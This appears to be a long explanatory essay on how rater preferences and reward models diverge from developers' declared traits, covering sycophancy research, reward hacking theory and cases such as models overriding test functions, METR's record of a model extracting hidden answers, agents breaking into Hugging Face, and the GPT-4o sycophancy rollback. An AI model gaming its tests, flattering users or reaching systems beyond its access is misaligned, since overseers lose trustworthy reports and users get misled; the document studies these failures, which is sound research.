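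The earlier version of the reward model scored harmless responses lower, with an imprint of −0.85 for harmlessness. Training on HH-RLHF reversed this, raising the imprint to 2.09 in the later version, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. For scale, the later version's scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. Helpfulness, protecting privacy and positive sentiment also had large imprints, while sexually explicit content and claims to be human-like lowered the score.

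Declared traits fare better here than in the results on sycophancy. The traits that the data was collected to teach did become rewarded, harmlessness most of all. But eloquence kept well over half of its earlier effect. If a developer trained a model on these scores with the penalty β from the earlier formula set at 1, being harmless would multiply a response's odds by about 8, and being eloquent by about 2.2.

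*SEAL* counts privacy as a "spoiler" only because it is not one of the two "target" traits, though many developers would gladly declare it. Honesty is not a target either. *SEAL* measures how well this reward model learned two intended traits, not whether it rewards everything a developer would want.

Revel and colleagues also found that the earlier version of the reward model preferred the rater's chosen response in 57% of pairs, and the later version in 74%. In the remaining 26%, which the researchers call alignment resistance, the later version still scored the rejected response higher, even after training on those choices. The next table divides the pairs by what happened between the two versions. Its last column shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, judging only by helpfulness and harmlessness, agreed with the rater in the pairs where it had a preference.

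| Did the reward model agree with the rater? | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after training on HH-RLHF | 48% | 86% |
| Only after | 26% | 74% |
| Only before | 8% | 47% |
| Neither before nor after | 18% | 34% |

Where the reward model kept disagreeing with the rater, GPT-4 Turbo usually disagreed with the rater too. The raters may have chosen badly or at random. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs, and when the researchers read samples, the two responses were often indistinguishable. The two models may also have learned, from similar text, a meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" that differs from the raters'. Revel and colleagues lean towards both explanations, but they couldn't test the second without access to the pretraining text.

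In a last experiment, another language model reworded 1% of the pairs, changing the tone but not the meaning. The analysis covered only responses whose labels for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features tracked, only sentiment had a significant effect. The odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong response rose by about 12 or 13% when the chosen response became less positive or the rejected one became more positive. The effect is small, but a policy can easily produce a cheerful tone on every prompt.

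### Why raters depart from their instructions

A rater can quickly see whether an answer is friendly and well organised, but checking whether it is true takes time and sometimes expertise. Sharma and colleagues tested how raters judge answers that are hard to check. They collected 266 common misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. "Climate change is a hoax" was among the easiest, and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" was among the hardest. For each misconception, crowd workers who could not look anything up compared a response that corrected the user and explained why with a persuasive response that agreed with the user.

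The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no stake in being agreed with, since the mistaken user was someone else. The quality of the argument probably misled them. Better instructions would do little about this, because raters who try to reward the truth will still reward falsehoods they can't detect.

Raters who can't check whether a response is accurate have to judge it on some other basis. Suppose raters compare pairs in which one response is accurate and the other agrees with a mistaken user. In 40% of the pairs they can check the facts, and they always choose the accurate response. In the rest they choose the agreeable one 70% of the time. The accurate response then wins 58% of all comparisons (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3), and a developer who saw only this total would conclude that the raters reward accuracy. But they reward agreement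 on the questions that are too hard to check, and a reward model that can distinguish hard questions from easy ones could learn to do the same.

Instructions also leave raters some discretion. Raters asked to judge which response is more "helpful" must still decide how much a refusal should count against a response, and whether a frank statement of uncertainty serves the user or fails to answer the question. HH-RLHF raters took 14 points off for uncertainty. Movva and colleagues think these raters sensibly prefer a useful answer where one is possible, but worry that a model will just learn to avoid expressing uncertainty. They note earlier evidence that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident. Raters may also have incentives, such as being paid by the task, to settle for a quick impression.

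Raters also disagree. Community Alignment identifies its raters by number, which let Movva and colleagues estimate how much each feature's effect varied from person to person. Raters disagreed most about formatting. Most raters strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A reward model that learns one score for everybody will favour lists, so the minority will get lists too.

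Random disagreement among raters does less harm than one might expect. When raters choose at random between two near-identical responses, they weaken every feature's weight without favouring any feature, and more comparisons would make the pattern clearer. A leaning that most raters share doesn't average out, and collecting more comparisons from the same kind of rater only strengthens it in the reward model.

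A rater's judgement can also mislead even when the rater has the facts right. People value some things for their own sake (terminal goals) and others as means (instrumental goals). Consulting sources, for example, is mostly a means of getting an answer right, but a rater may reward it directly because good answers usually involve it.

A small calculation shows how much damage this can do. Suppose a research assistant earns one point for a correct answer, which ends the task. The grader adds 0.1 points each time the assistant consults a source, and points earned one step later count for 5% less. Answering straight away earns 1. If the assistant consults k sources and then answers, it earns

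0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95ᵏ⁻¹) + 0.95ᵏ = 2 − 0.95ᵏ

This total keeps rising with k, so the policy that earns the most reward is to keep consulting sources and never answer. It earns 2 points from the grader but is worth nothing to the user, who wanted only the answer. Any bonus above 0.05 would have the same result. The bonus looks harmless to a rater comparing two finished answers, because it only favours the better-researched one. It becomes a problem when the model can collect it repeatedly. Capping the number of steps would limit the loss, as would giving the bonus only when the answer is right.

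### What the reward model adds

Even if the raters' comparisons were perfect, the reward model trained on them could depart from them. Sharma and colleagues used their set of misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic used in training Claude 2. It scored the sycophantic response above a short, unexplained correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions it still favored the sycophantic response 45% of the time.

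They also instructed a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 responses to each misconception, and used the reward model to choose the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen response was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A grader that always preferred the truth would have reduced this only to about 25%, because for some misconceptions none of the 4,096 responses was truthful.

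The reward model did not always increase sycophancy. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an ordinary assistant, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes and adopted their wrong answers less often than the assistant normally did. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model being trained increasingly slanted its feedback to suit the user and repeated users' mistakes more. It was already sycophantic before that stage, which Sharma and colleagues attribute partly to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. They argue that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy would have trained it out, which this one did not. So the reward model may have mainly failed to penalise sycophancy, rather than actively rewarding it, and its effect on the trained model depended on which responses it had to choose from.

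Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, so what it rewards also depends on what that model has learned. Christian found that reward models built on Llama favoured words about achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. To test this, Christian gave the reward models 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked the possible one-word answers by score. Half the versions asked for the worst thing instead, to check that a reward model wasn't just giving certain words high scores whatever the question. The preferences reversed, as expected.

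The gap between the two families was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, and is easier to see in the highest-scoring answers. On average, five of the top ten words for the Gemma reward models concerned relationships, such as "love" and "harmony", and none concerned achievement or independence. The Llama reward models averaged 3.67 words about relationships and 2.33 about achievement or independence, with "freedom" and "opportunity" among the high scorers.

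To find the source of the gap, the study looked at the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to the same words. Llama and Gemma already differed in the same direction before reward-model training, and even before supervised fine-tuning. In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, the Llama model leaned more towards "freedom" and the Gemma model more towards "love", and the gap mostly grew with size.

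In a controlled experiment, it took roughly 100,000 preference comparisons or more to bring two reward models with such a difference close together. The researchers trained one from a three-billion-parameter Llama and the other from a two-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed the same. They repeated the experiment with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another source and found that the amount of data mattered, while the source made little difference.

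That figure doesn't apply to every reward model. One based on Alibaba's Qwen family favoured relationship words even more than Gemma's did, and 100,000 comparisons didn't close its gap with either of the others. A large difference also remained between Llama and Gemma reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their method was designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, and it may have preserved the model's values too. The researchers tested only a few dimensions of value, mostly through one-word answers, and it is less clear how much the same leanings affect the scores of long, ordinary responses.

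Still, the finding complicates the strong claim in a way that studying the raters alone would not reveal. If a policy trained with a Gemma-based reward model turns out warmer than one trained with a Llama-based reward model, both have acquired what their reward models rewarded. But the difference between them is neither something raters asked for nor something a developer declared. It came from the reward model's base model, which the developer may have chosen for its cost or benchmark scores.

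### AI judges with written principles

An AI judge seems to let a developer avoid relying on human raters. The developer can write the declared traits into the judge's instructions, and the judge will apply them to every response without tiring. Anthropic split the work between humans and AI for Claude 2, training its reward model on human choices about helpfulness and AI choices about harmlessness.

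Sharma and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale. Before the reward model scored a conversation, they inserted an opening exchange in which the user asked the assistant to answer honestly and ignore the user's own mistakes, and the assistant agreed. This version selected less sycophantic responses than the ordinary reward model did. So the reward model had some ability to recognise sycophancy that it didn't normally use, and stating the principle plainly led it to use more of that ability. It still did much worse than the hypothetical grader that always preferred the truth. Telling a judge to value truth doesn't teach it what is true, and on hard questions an AI judge is in much the same position as the crowd workers who couldn't look anything up.

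Principles can correct more specific faults in the data. The strongest preference Movva and colleagues found on LMArena was against refusals. In the clearest cases, voters had chosen an unsafe answer over a proper refusal of a toxic request. The researchers reversed the votes in the 1,000 clearest cases and trained a reward model on the result. On the safety questions of a standard test, it picked the right answer 46.2% of the time, compared with 8.9% for a reward model trained on the original votes and 25% for guessing. Its performance on the other parts of the test didn't measurably change. The researchers decided that safety should prevail and used the data analysis to identify which votes to reverse. Applying a rule to a few percent of the comparisons, or fewer, can evidently change what a reward model rewards.

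An AI judge has its own biases, however. A judge built on Llama and one built on Gemma could weigh independence and warmth differently where the same principle leaves room for interpretation. In *SEAL*, Revel and colleagues found that some of their feature labels changed when a different language model did the labelling, and they warn that using language models to assess other language models can be circular. If the judge and the policy have learned similar habits from similar text, the judge may not recognise those habits as faults.

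This weakness is hard to detect by measuring agreement, the usual method. Two AI judges that agree may just share a bias, as the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo may have done in the pairs where both contradicted the rater. Researchers can test for simple biases more directly by swapping the order of the two responses, or padding one with empty sentences, and seeing whether the verdict changes. There is no equally simple test for whether a judge interprets "honest" as its developer does.

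Human raters and AI judges also fail in different ways, which is an argument for using both. Random disagreements among human raters average out, but a single AI judge that scores every response repeats the same errors.

### When the raters may be right

A defender of the raters could dispute the impression so far that a gap between declared and rewarded traits is a fault in the rewards. On this view, raters' choices are evidence about what people want, developers write declarations with little such evidence, and the declaration may need changing where the two conflict.

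The data gives this reply some support. PRISM raters disliked responses that pushed a definite opinion on contentious topics, and disliked responses that declined to give any opinion even more. They wanted the model to engage and to be balanced, which a developer who had declared neutrality and implemented it as polite refusal could have learned from them. The general preference for direct, relevant, well-organised answers hardly corrupts anyone's values. Even the reward model's 95% preference for sycophantic responses over short corrections is partly reasonable, since just telling users they are wrong doesn't help them much. The preference mostly reversed once the correction included an explanation.

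On matters of taste, raters' preferences are close to the only standard, since a developer can't make lists better than paragraphs by declaring them so. But the evidence counts against imposing the majority's taste on everyone. Movva and colleagues showed that they could predict a person's formatting preferences somewhat better by using a handful of that person's past choices. They suggest that developers personalise harmless features like formatting but not political ones.

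The reply is much weaker when raters don't know the relevant facts. Someone who prefers a persuasive falsehood because they can't check it has not shown that they want to be deceived, and would presumably change their vote if they learned the facts. The crowd workers' choices support this, since they mostly chose the truth when the misconception was easy to recognise. A useful test for any rewarded trait is whether raters would still reward it if they knew what the developer knows. They would still like lists and would keep much of their impatience with needless hedging, but they would mostly stop preferring answers that agree with a mistaken user.

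Developers can have good reason to declare traits that conflict with raters' preferences, even when those preferences are informed. The LMArena voters who chose unsafe answers over refusals probably knew what they were choosing. Their votes are evidence of what those users wanted, but some of the harm from a model that helps with violent or illegal requests falls on other people, who had no vote. Raters also don't always represent users. The crowd workers in HH-RLHF, visitors to LMArena and Reddit's voters want different things, and a developer who sets the declaration aside in favour of "what people prefer" must still decide which of these people to follow.

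## How far do models exploit a flawed score?

Raters' choices often lean only slightly one way, but training can magnify these leanings, along with any other flaw in the score. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case, in which the company trained an agent (a program that takes actions) to steer a boat in the racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed the points would reflect progress in the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it circled, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet without finishing the course, the agent scored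 on average 20% more than human players.

Nobody had told the boat agent in words to finish the race, but language models receive written instructions, so their gaming can go against an explicit request.

### Hackable and unhackable scores

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a score that training can exploit. They compare a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with the proxy reward used in training. Let J_true(π) and J_proxy(π) be the average rewards that a policy π earns under each. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

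J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the behaviour worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In one example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms. It earns a fixed number of points for each room it cleans, and its total reward is the sum of those points.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value of the same rooms | Is the proxy hackable? |
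|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner prefers two clean rooms. |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes. Cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 and cleaning only the kitchen scores 1, but the kitchen alone is worth more to the owner. |

The designer can safely leave the kitchen out of the proxy, but not both the kitchen and the bedroom. Skalse and colleagues suggest that omissions are harmless as long as everything left out matters less, combined, than any single thing the proxy includes. Even an unhackable proxy guarantees rather little. Under the proxy in the first row, a robot gets the highest possible score by cleaning the attic and bedroom, even though the kitchen stays dirty.

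This small amount of safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The proxy in the first row gives them scores of 1 and 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9. Choosing the attic-only policy therefore raises the proxy score by 0.1 and lowers the true value by 0.9, or nearly one clean room.

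Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Among all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If the proxy and the true reward weight those actions in different proportions, some small change in the frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other. This remains true among only the policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic. But with a finite list of policies, such as the robot's eight combinations of rooms, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

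The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It also assumes a set of policies with "volume", in which the probabilities can vary freely in every direction. Language models choose at random, but a network's parameters can produce only a thin slice of the possible probability distributions over texts. Skalse and colleagues show by example that some sets without volume allow unhackable proxies and others don't, so the theorem doesn't settle whether such proxies exist for real models.

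They also say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the harm is tiny or training would never reach the policies involved. For example, a proxy for washing dishes is technically hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, even though a dishwashing robot would never do that. The theorem therefore shows that safety can't be guaranteed, but experiments are needed to measure how often gaming occurs in practice.

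### Why the score keeps rising after the behaviour gets worse

Goodhart's law, usually traced to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains how this applies to language models. Early in training, responses that score higher are mostly better. Later, the model writes kinds of response that were rare in the grader's training data, where superficial signs of quality have more influence on the score. The grader's score then keeps rising while the true quality of the responses peaks and falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

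A small example with the replicator equation reproduces this pattern. Suppose 20% of a model's responses to a prompt are good, 79.9% are poor, and 0.1% are worthless but exploit a flaw in the grader. The grader gives good responses 1 point, poor ones 0, and exploiting ones 2. After t units of training, each kind's share is proportional to its starting share multiplied by exp(score × t).

| Amount of training, t | Good | Poor | Exploiting | Average score |
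|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 79.9% | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 63.4% | 34.3% | 2.3% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 74.3% | 5.4% | 20.3% | 1.15 |
| 6 | 33.0% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 1.66 |
| 8 | 6.3% | under 0.1% | 93.7% | 1.94 |

The share of good responses peaks at about 78%, near t = 3.3, when the average score passes 1. After that, a good response scores below average, so training makes it less likely. A developer who watched only the average score would see steady improvement, and even one who read a sample of responses at t = 2 would find only about one exploiting response in 43 and might reasonably decide to continue. Stopping near the peak would avoid most of the damage, but finding the peak requires some measure of the true score. A KL penalty with β at about 0.3 would also avoid most of the damage.

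Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such curves in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements of every response would have cost too much, so they treated the score of one large reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised against those. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. When they simply picked the best of many responses, the true score followed

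d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the KL penalty). The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models gave higher peaks.

More recent experiments show the same divergence with other measures of the truth. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trains a policy against one AI grader, then evaluates it with three strong AI judges from different model families so that the result depends less on any single judge. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to write short biographies of historical figures. The score combined the number of facts, the proportion that were true,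 and a language model's rating of overall quality. The model learned to raise its total score by including many more facts, though a smaller proportion of them were true.

The decline can be more sudden than the 2022 formulas suggest. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments with simpler agents in which the true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising. They also cite a study that built flawed proxies for nine settings and found that agents gamed them in five.

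### A loophole in a coding test

*Steering RL Training*, a report from December 2025, studies a mistake a developer could easily make. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard exercises from LeetCode, a programming website. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would check the solution. But the software let a solution define its own run_tests(), which replaced the real one, and nobody told the model this was possible.

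Before training, about 0.09% of responses gamed the tests or tried to. Each training step used 256 responses, so this happened roughly once every four steps, which was often enough for training to reinforce it. In every run without countermeasures, the model learned to game the tests within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, it gamed 79% of the evaluation problems, even though the researchers had varied the function's name to check that it hadn't just memorised "run_tests". Its methods included writing tests that checked nothing and tests that fit its own wrong answers.

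The same training without the loophole produced almost no gaming. Both sets of runs used the same starting model and problems, so the difference must come from the loophole. In another 14% of cases, the model trained with the loophole solved the problem correctly but replaced the tests anyway, so it had learned to do this even when it didn't raise the score.

One remedy is to detect gaming and subtract points for it. When the researchers used a perfect detector, which compared each response with the real tests, gaming stayed near 0%. When they discarded gamed responses instead of penalising them, it rose slightly to 0.9%. Both groups of models also solved more problems than the model trained without the loophole. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a study for ICLR 2026, used this environment and a medical one. Its best methods kept gaming from rising significantly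 while matching the performance of models that had no loophole.

Those results now look less secure. The December 2025 report used three runs per setting. Wong and colleagues ran each setting ten times, for 400 steps, and found that simple penalties based on realistic detectors mostly failed. The model often learned to write gamed responses that the detector missed.

The detectors' overall accuracy mattered less than whether their errors followed a pattern. Wong and colleagues tested this with artificial detectors, made by randomly flipping some perfect labels. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these did at least as well as realistic detectors that were equally or more accurate before training. The rewards help explain why. Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that ran earned 0.5, so a gamed response earned 3.5. An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earned about 1.55 on average. If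 a detector that is right 90% of the time deducts 3 points from every response it flags, the averages become 0.8 for gaming and about 1.25 for honest attempts. The model can raise its average for gaming above 0.8 only if the detector's errors are predictable, because training can then favour the gamed responses that escape the penalty.

Easier problems also reduced gaming. On the standard problems, where Qwen3-4B initially solved 20%, all ten runs without a detector learned to game. On an easier set, where it initially solved 49%, only six of ten did, and gaming began about 70 steps later on average. Training twice as long on the easy set changed little. Gaming still scored 3.5 points there, against roughly 2 for honest work. Four of the ten runs therefore did not learn a trait that would have raised their scores, which counts against the strong claim.

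GRPO's scaling of scores within each group may be part of the reason. In a group of 16 with three honest successes and one gamed response, the gamed response gets a push of about 1.7. With eight honest successes, the push is about 0.9, and each honest success gets the same push. Wong and colleagues likewise suggest that more frequent correct answers help limit gaming.

### Half marks for agreeing

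The medical environment resembles a flawed rater more closely. Each prompt contains a patient's question followed by a suggested diagnosis, which is right half the time. The model earns 1 point for an answer that agrees with a physician's and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient. Wong and colleagues intended this scoring to imitate a grader that mainly rewards correctness but leans towards agreement.

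The model became more sycophantic, although a correct answer always earned more than a merely agreeable one. Wong and colleagues call this a suboptimal strategy, which is true for a model that knows the answers. But always agreeing earns 1 point half the time and 0.5 the other half, for an average of 0.75. A model that ignored the patient's suggestion would need to be right nearly three-quarters of the time to do as well, even with partial credit for wrong answers that happened to match the patient's. For a small model facing hard medical questions, agreeing may well have earned more. A grader that always scores correct answers above merely agreeable ones can therefore still teach sycophancy, because the model can't always produce the correct answer.

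Simple penalties had little effect here too, and one kind had none. Wong and colleagues then combined several changes, including easier questions and, in one version, a stronger AI judge to detect sycophancy. Sycophantic answers fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the half marks. In the biography task, similar changes with a stronger judge cut the rate of gaming by 86 points, but a detector that read the model's internal activity cut it by only 9.

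### Many loopholes instead of one

EleutherAI, an AI research group, had much more trouble getting models to game its tests. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed checker, and a separate secure checker shows whether the solution works. Some exploits are trivial, such as including a particular phrase in a comment. In a harder kind, the checker computes the expected answers from the same inputs it passes to the submitted code, so the code can replace them with inputs whose answers are known. Every problem contains hints, disguised as specifications or error messages, that the model could in principle use to work out the exploit.

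EleutherAI trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3 with many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to game the score very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between scores from a flawed checker and a secure one grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward. Part of that gap came from honest but faulty solutions that the flawed checker accepted.

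These models are larger than the Qwen3-4B that gamed LeetCode in every run. The number of loopholes probably accounts for much of the difference. In the LeetCode environment, one trick works on every problem, so each success makes the model more likely to use it on all of them. With 26 exploits, a success on one problem often doesn't help the model exploit the next, and it would have to learn something more general, such as looking for weaknesses in the checker. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise in this way across coding problems.

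### Does gaming carry over to other tasks?

The LeetCode runs are strong evidence that behaviour follows the score when the score and the instructions conflict. The prompt asked for a solution, the score also rewarded a fake test, and the model usually wrote the fake test. But the model may have learned only to replace test functions, which would be too narrow to count as a trait. Calling it dishonest, or saying that it seeks high scores, would require evidence from tasks on other subjects that don't have the same loophole.

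EleutherAI also tested transfer between exploits, but used fine-tuning instead of rewarding models for gaming. It trained models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 other kinds. When asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited the checker in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%.

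The two models were about equally able to find new exploits, but only GPT-OSS often did so unprompted. Similar training on the same examples had given it something closer to a general tendency to game coding tests. This doesn't show that rewards produce such a tendency, because the models were imitating examples and every task involved code. The difference between the families suggests that no simple claim about whether gaming transfers will hold for all models.

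Fine-tuning examples can also prepare a model to learn gaming later. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on examples that included gamed solutions before reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed those solutions and repeated the same reinforcement learning, gaming stayed near zero. Training still rewarded gaming, but the model rarely produced a gamed solution.

Wang and colleagues take a stronger view of transfer, concluding in their survey that gaming generalises widely. They argue that a model can learn to treat the grader as separate from the task and satisfy it by whatever means are easiest, and they expect this strategy to spread from harmless shortcuts to deception. This would explain why some models game in many settings, but it's a hypothesis about what the models have learned. EleutherAI's results for Qwen suggest that a model can also learn particular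 exploits without much of a general strategy.

Tests of finished models provide a different kind of evidence because outsiders choose the tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as any attempt to improve the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

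METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's figures show that the estimate depended almost entirely on how the evaluators treated cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
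| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. A later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

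GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in more than one way, on tasks that OpenAI had not designed. A single memorised trick can't easily explain this, which fits the idea that some models acquire a broader tendency to cheat. But METR believes that its prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat, so the rate doesn't depend on the model alone. The test results also don't show where the tendency came from. OpenAI's graders may have rewarded gaming by accident, but inferring this from the cheating would be circular. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR judged that their apparent motive was mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

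### How much better tests can do

One reply is that most of these failures are ordinary bugs. If a solution can replace the function that checks it, the developer should fix the function. Gaming in the LeetCode environment nearly disappeared when the researchers closed the loophole. METR made similar repairs to its own tests in January 2026, removing 15 tasks and revising 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to game or the scoring contained errors.

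This reply is persuasive where a correct answer exists and a program can recognise it. Developers can compare a flawed checker with a secure one, as EleutherAI does, and look for solutions that pass only the flawed one. They can also change the training. *Countdown-Code* found that penalties and cleaner fine-tuning examples both reduced gaming while preserving performance, more so than inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* keeps the same score but adds a penalty when training changes how the model predicts the words of the prompt, while still letting its responses change. This penalty kept gaming rates below 3% in three tasks where ordinary training led to rates of up to 100%.

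Repairs have limits, however, because a developer can close only the loopholes it knows about, and testers who find no gaming may have looked in the wrong places. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Wong and colleagues found that their improved detectors worked well in two of their environments, but they still don't regard detection as a substitute for designing the task carefully.

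Better graders also can't make up for criteria that leave out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates two reasons why a high score may not mean a good response. Sometimes the grader credits the response with meeting a criterion that stronger graders say it fails, which a better grader can fix. In other cases, the criteria are incomplete, so the response meets them even though judges who assess it without the rubric consider it worse overall.

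This second problem is probably more common for declared traits such as candour than for code, because those traits have no equivalent of a secure checker. A developer training for them may therefore have no independent way to tell when the true score starts to fall.

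## Which unwanted traits have reached released models?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users so much that the company withdrew it within days. A year later, it traced another unwanted trait, frequent mentions of goblins, to a reward it had designed for something else. OpenAI published accounts of both cases, and outsiders rarely get such information about the rewards used to train a released model.

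### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had already declared that it didn't want this behaviour. The Model Spec dated 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", which says the assistant should help users rather than flatter them and shouldn't change its position just to agree with them. In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that ignores the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. OpenAI classes a purely complimentary reply as a violation because it never mentions the pattern. The Model Spec also rules out white lies, such as assuring a user who has cheated on his girlfriend that she will forgive him.

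The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI acknowledges that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation.

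The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

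The covariance formula shows how this could happen. When a developer adds rewards together, a trait's covariance with the total is the weighted sum of its covariances with the separate rewards. OpenAI did not publish the real weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the primary reward gives sycophantic responses 0.2 points less than other responses on average, and the thumbs ratings give them 0.6 points more. If the thumbs ratings have 20% of the weight, sycophantic responses score 0.04 points lower overall (0.8 × −0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6), and training makes them rarer. At 30%, they score 0.04 points higher, and training makes them more common. Testing changes separately can miss this reversal. If sycophantic responses start 0.04 points lower and two changes each raise their relative score by 0.03, they score higher than other responses only when both changes are made.

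OpenAI says a reward supported the declared trait until other changes weakened that reward, so the company hadn't simply declared one thing and rewarded another. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy throughout, so the declaration can't explain why the behaviour changed. That fits the weak claim that a declaration affects a model only through training, and it suggests that rewarding a declared trait can work.

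The evidence that the thumbs ratings caused the change is weaker. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says the ratings "likely" amplified the shift. It doesn't describe a training run that left out only the ratings. It also found cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but no evidence of a broad effect. Outsiders can't check any of this, and OpenAI has some interest in which explanation of its mistake people accept.

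In its first explanation, OpenAI says it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to apply the Model Spec's principles. Most of the people who gave those ratings had probably never read the Model Spec.

### Choosing which version to launch

Before deciding whether to launch the trained model, OpenAI ran standard sets of test questions, which it calls offline evaluations. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive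 reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

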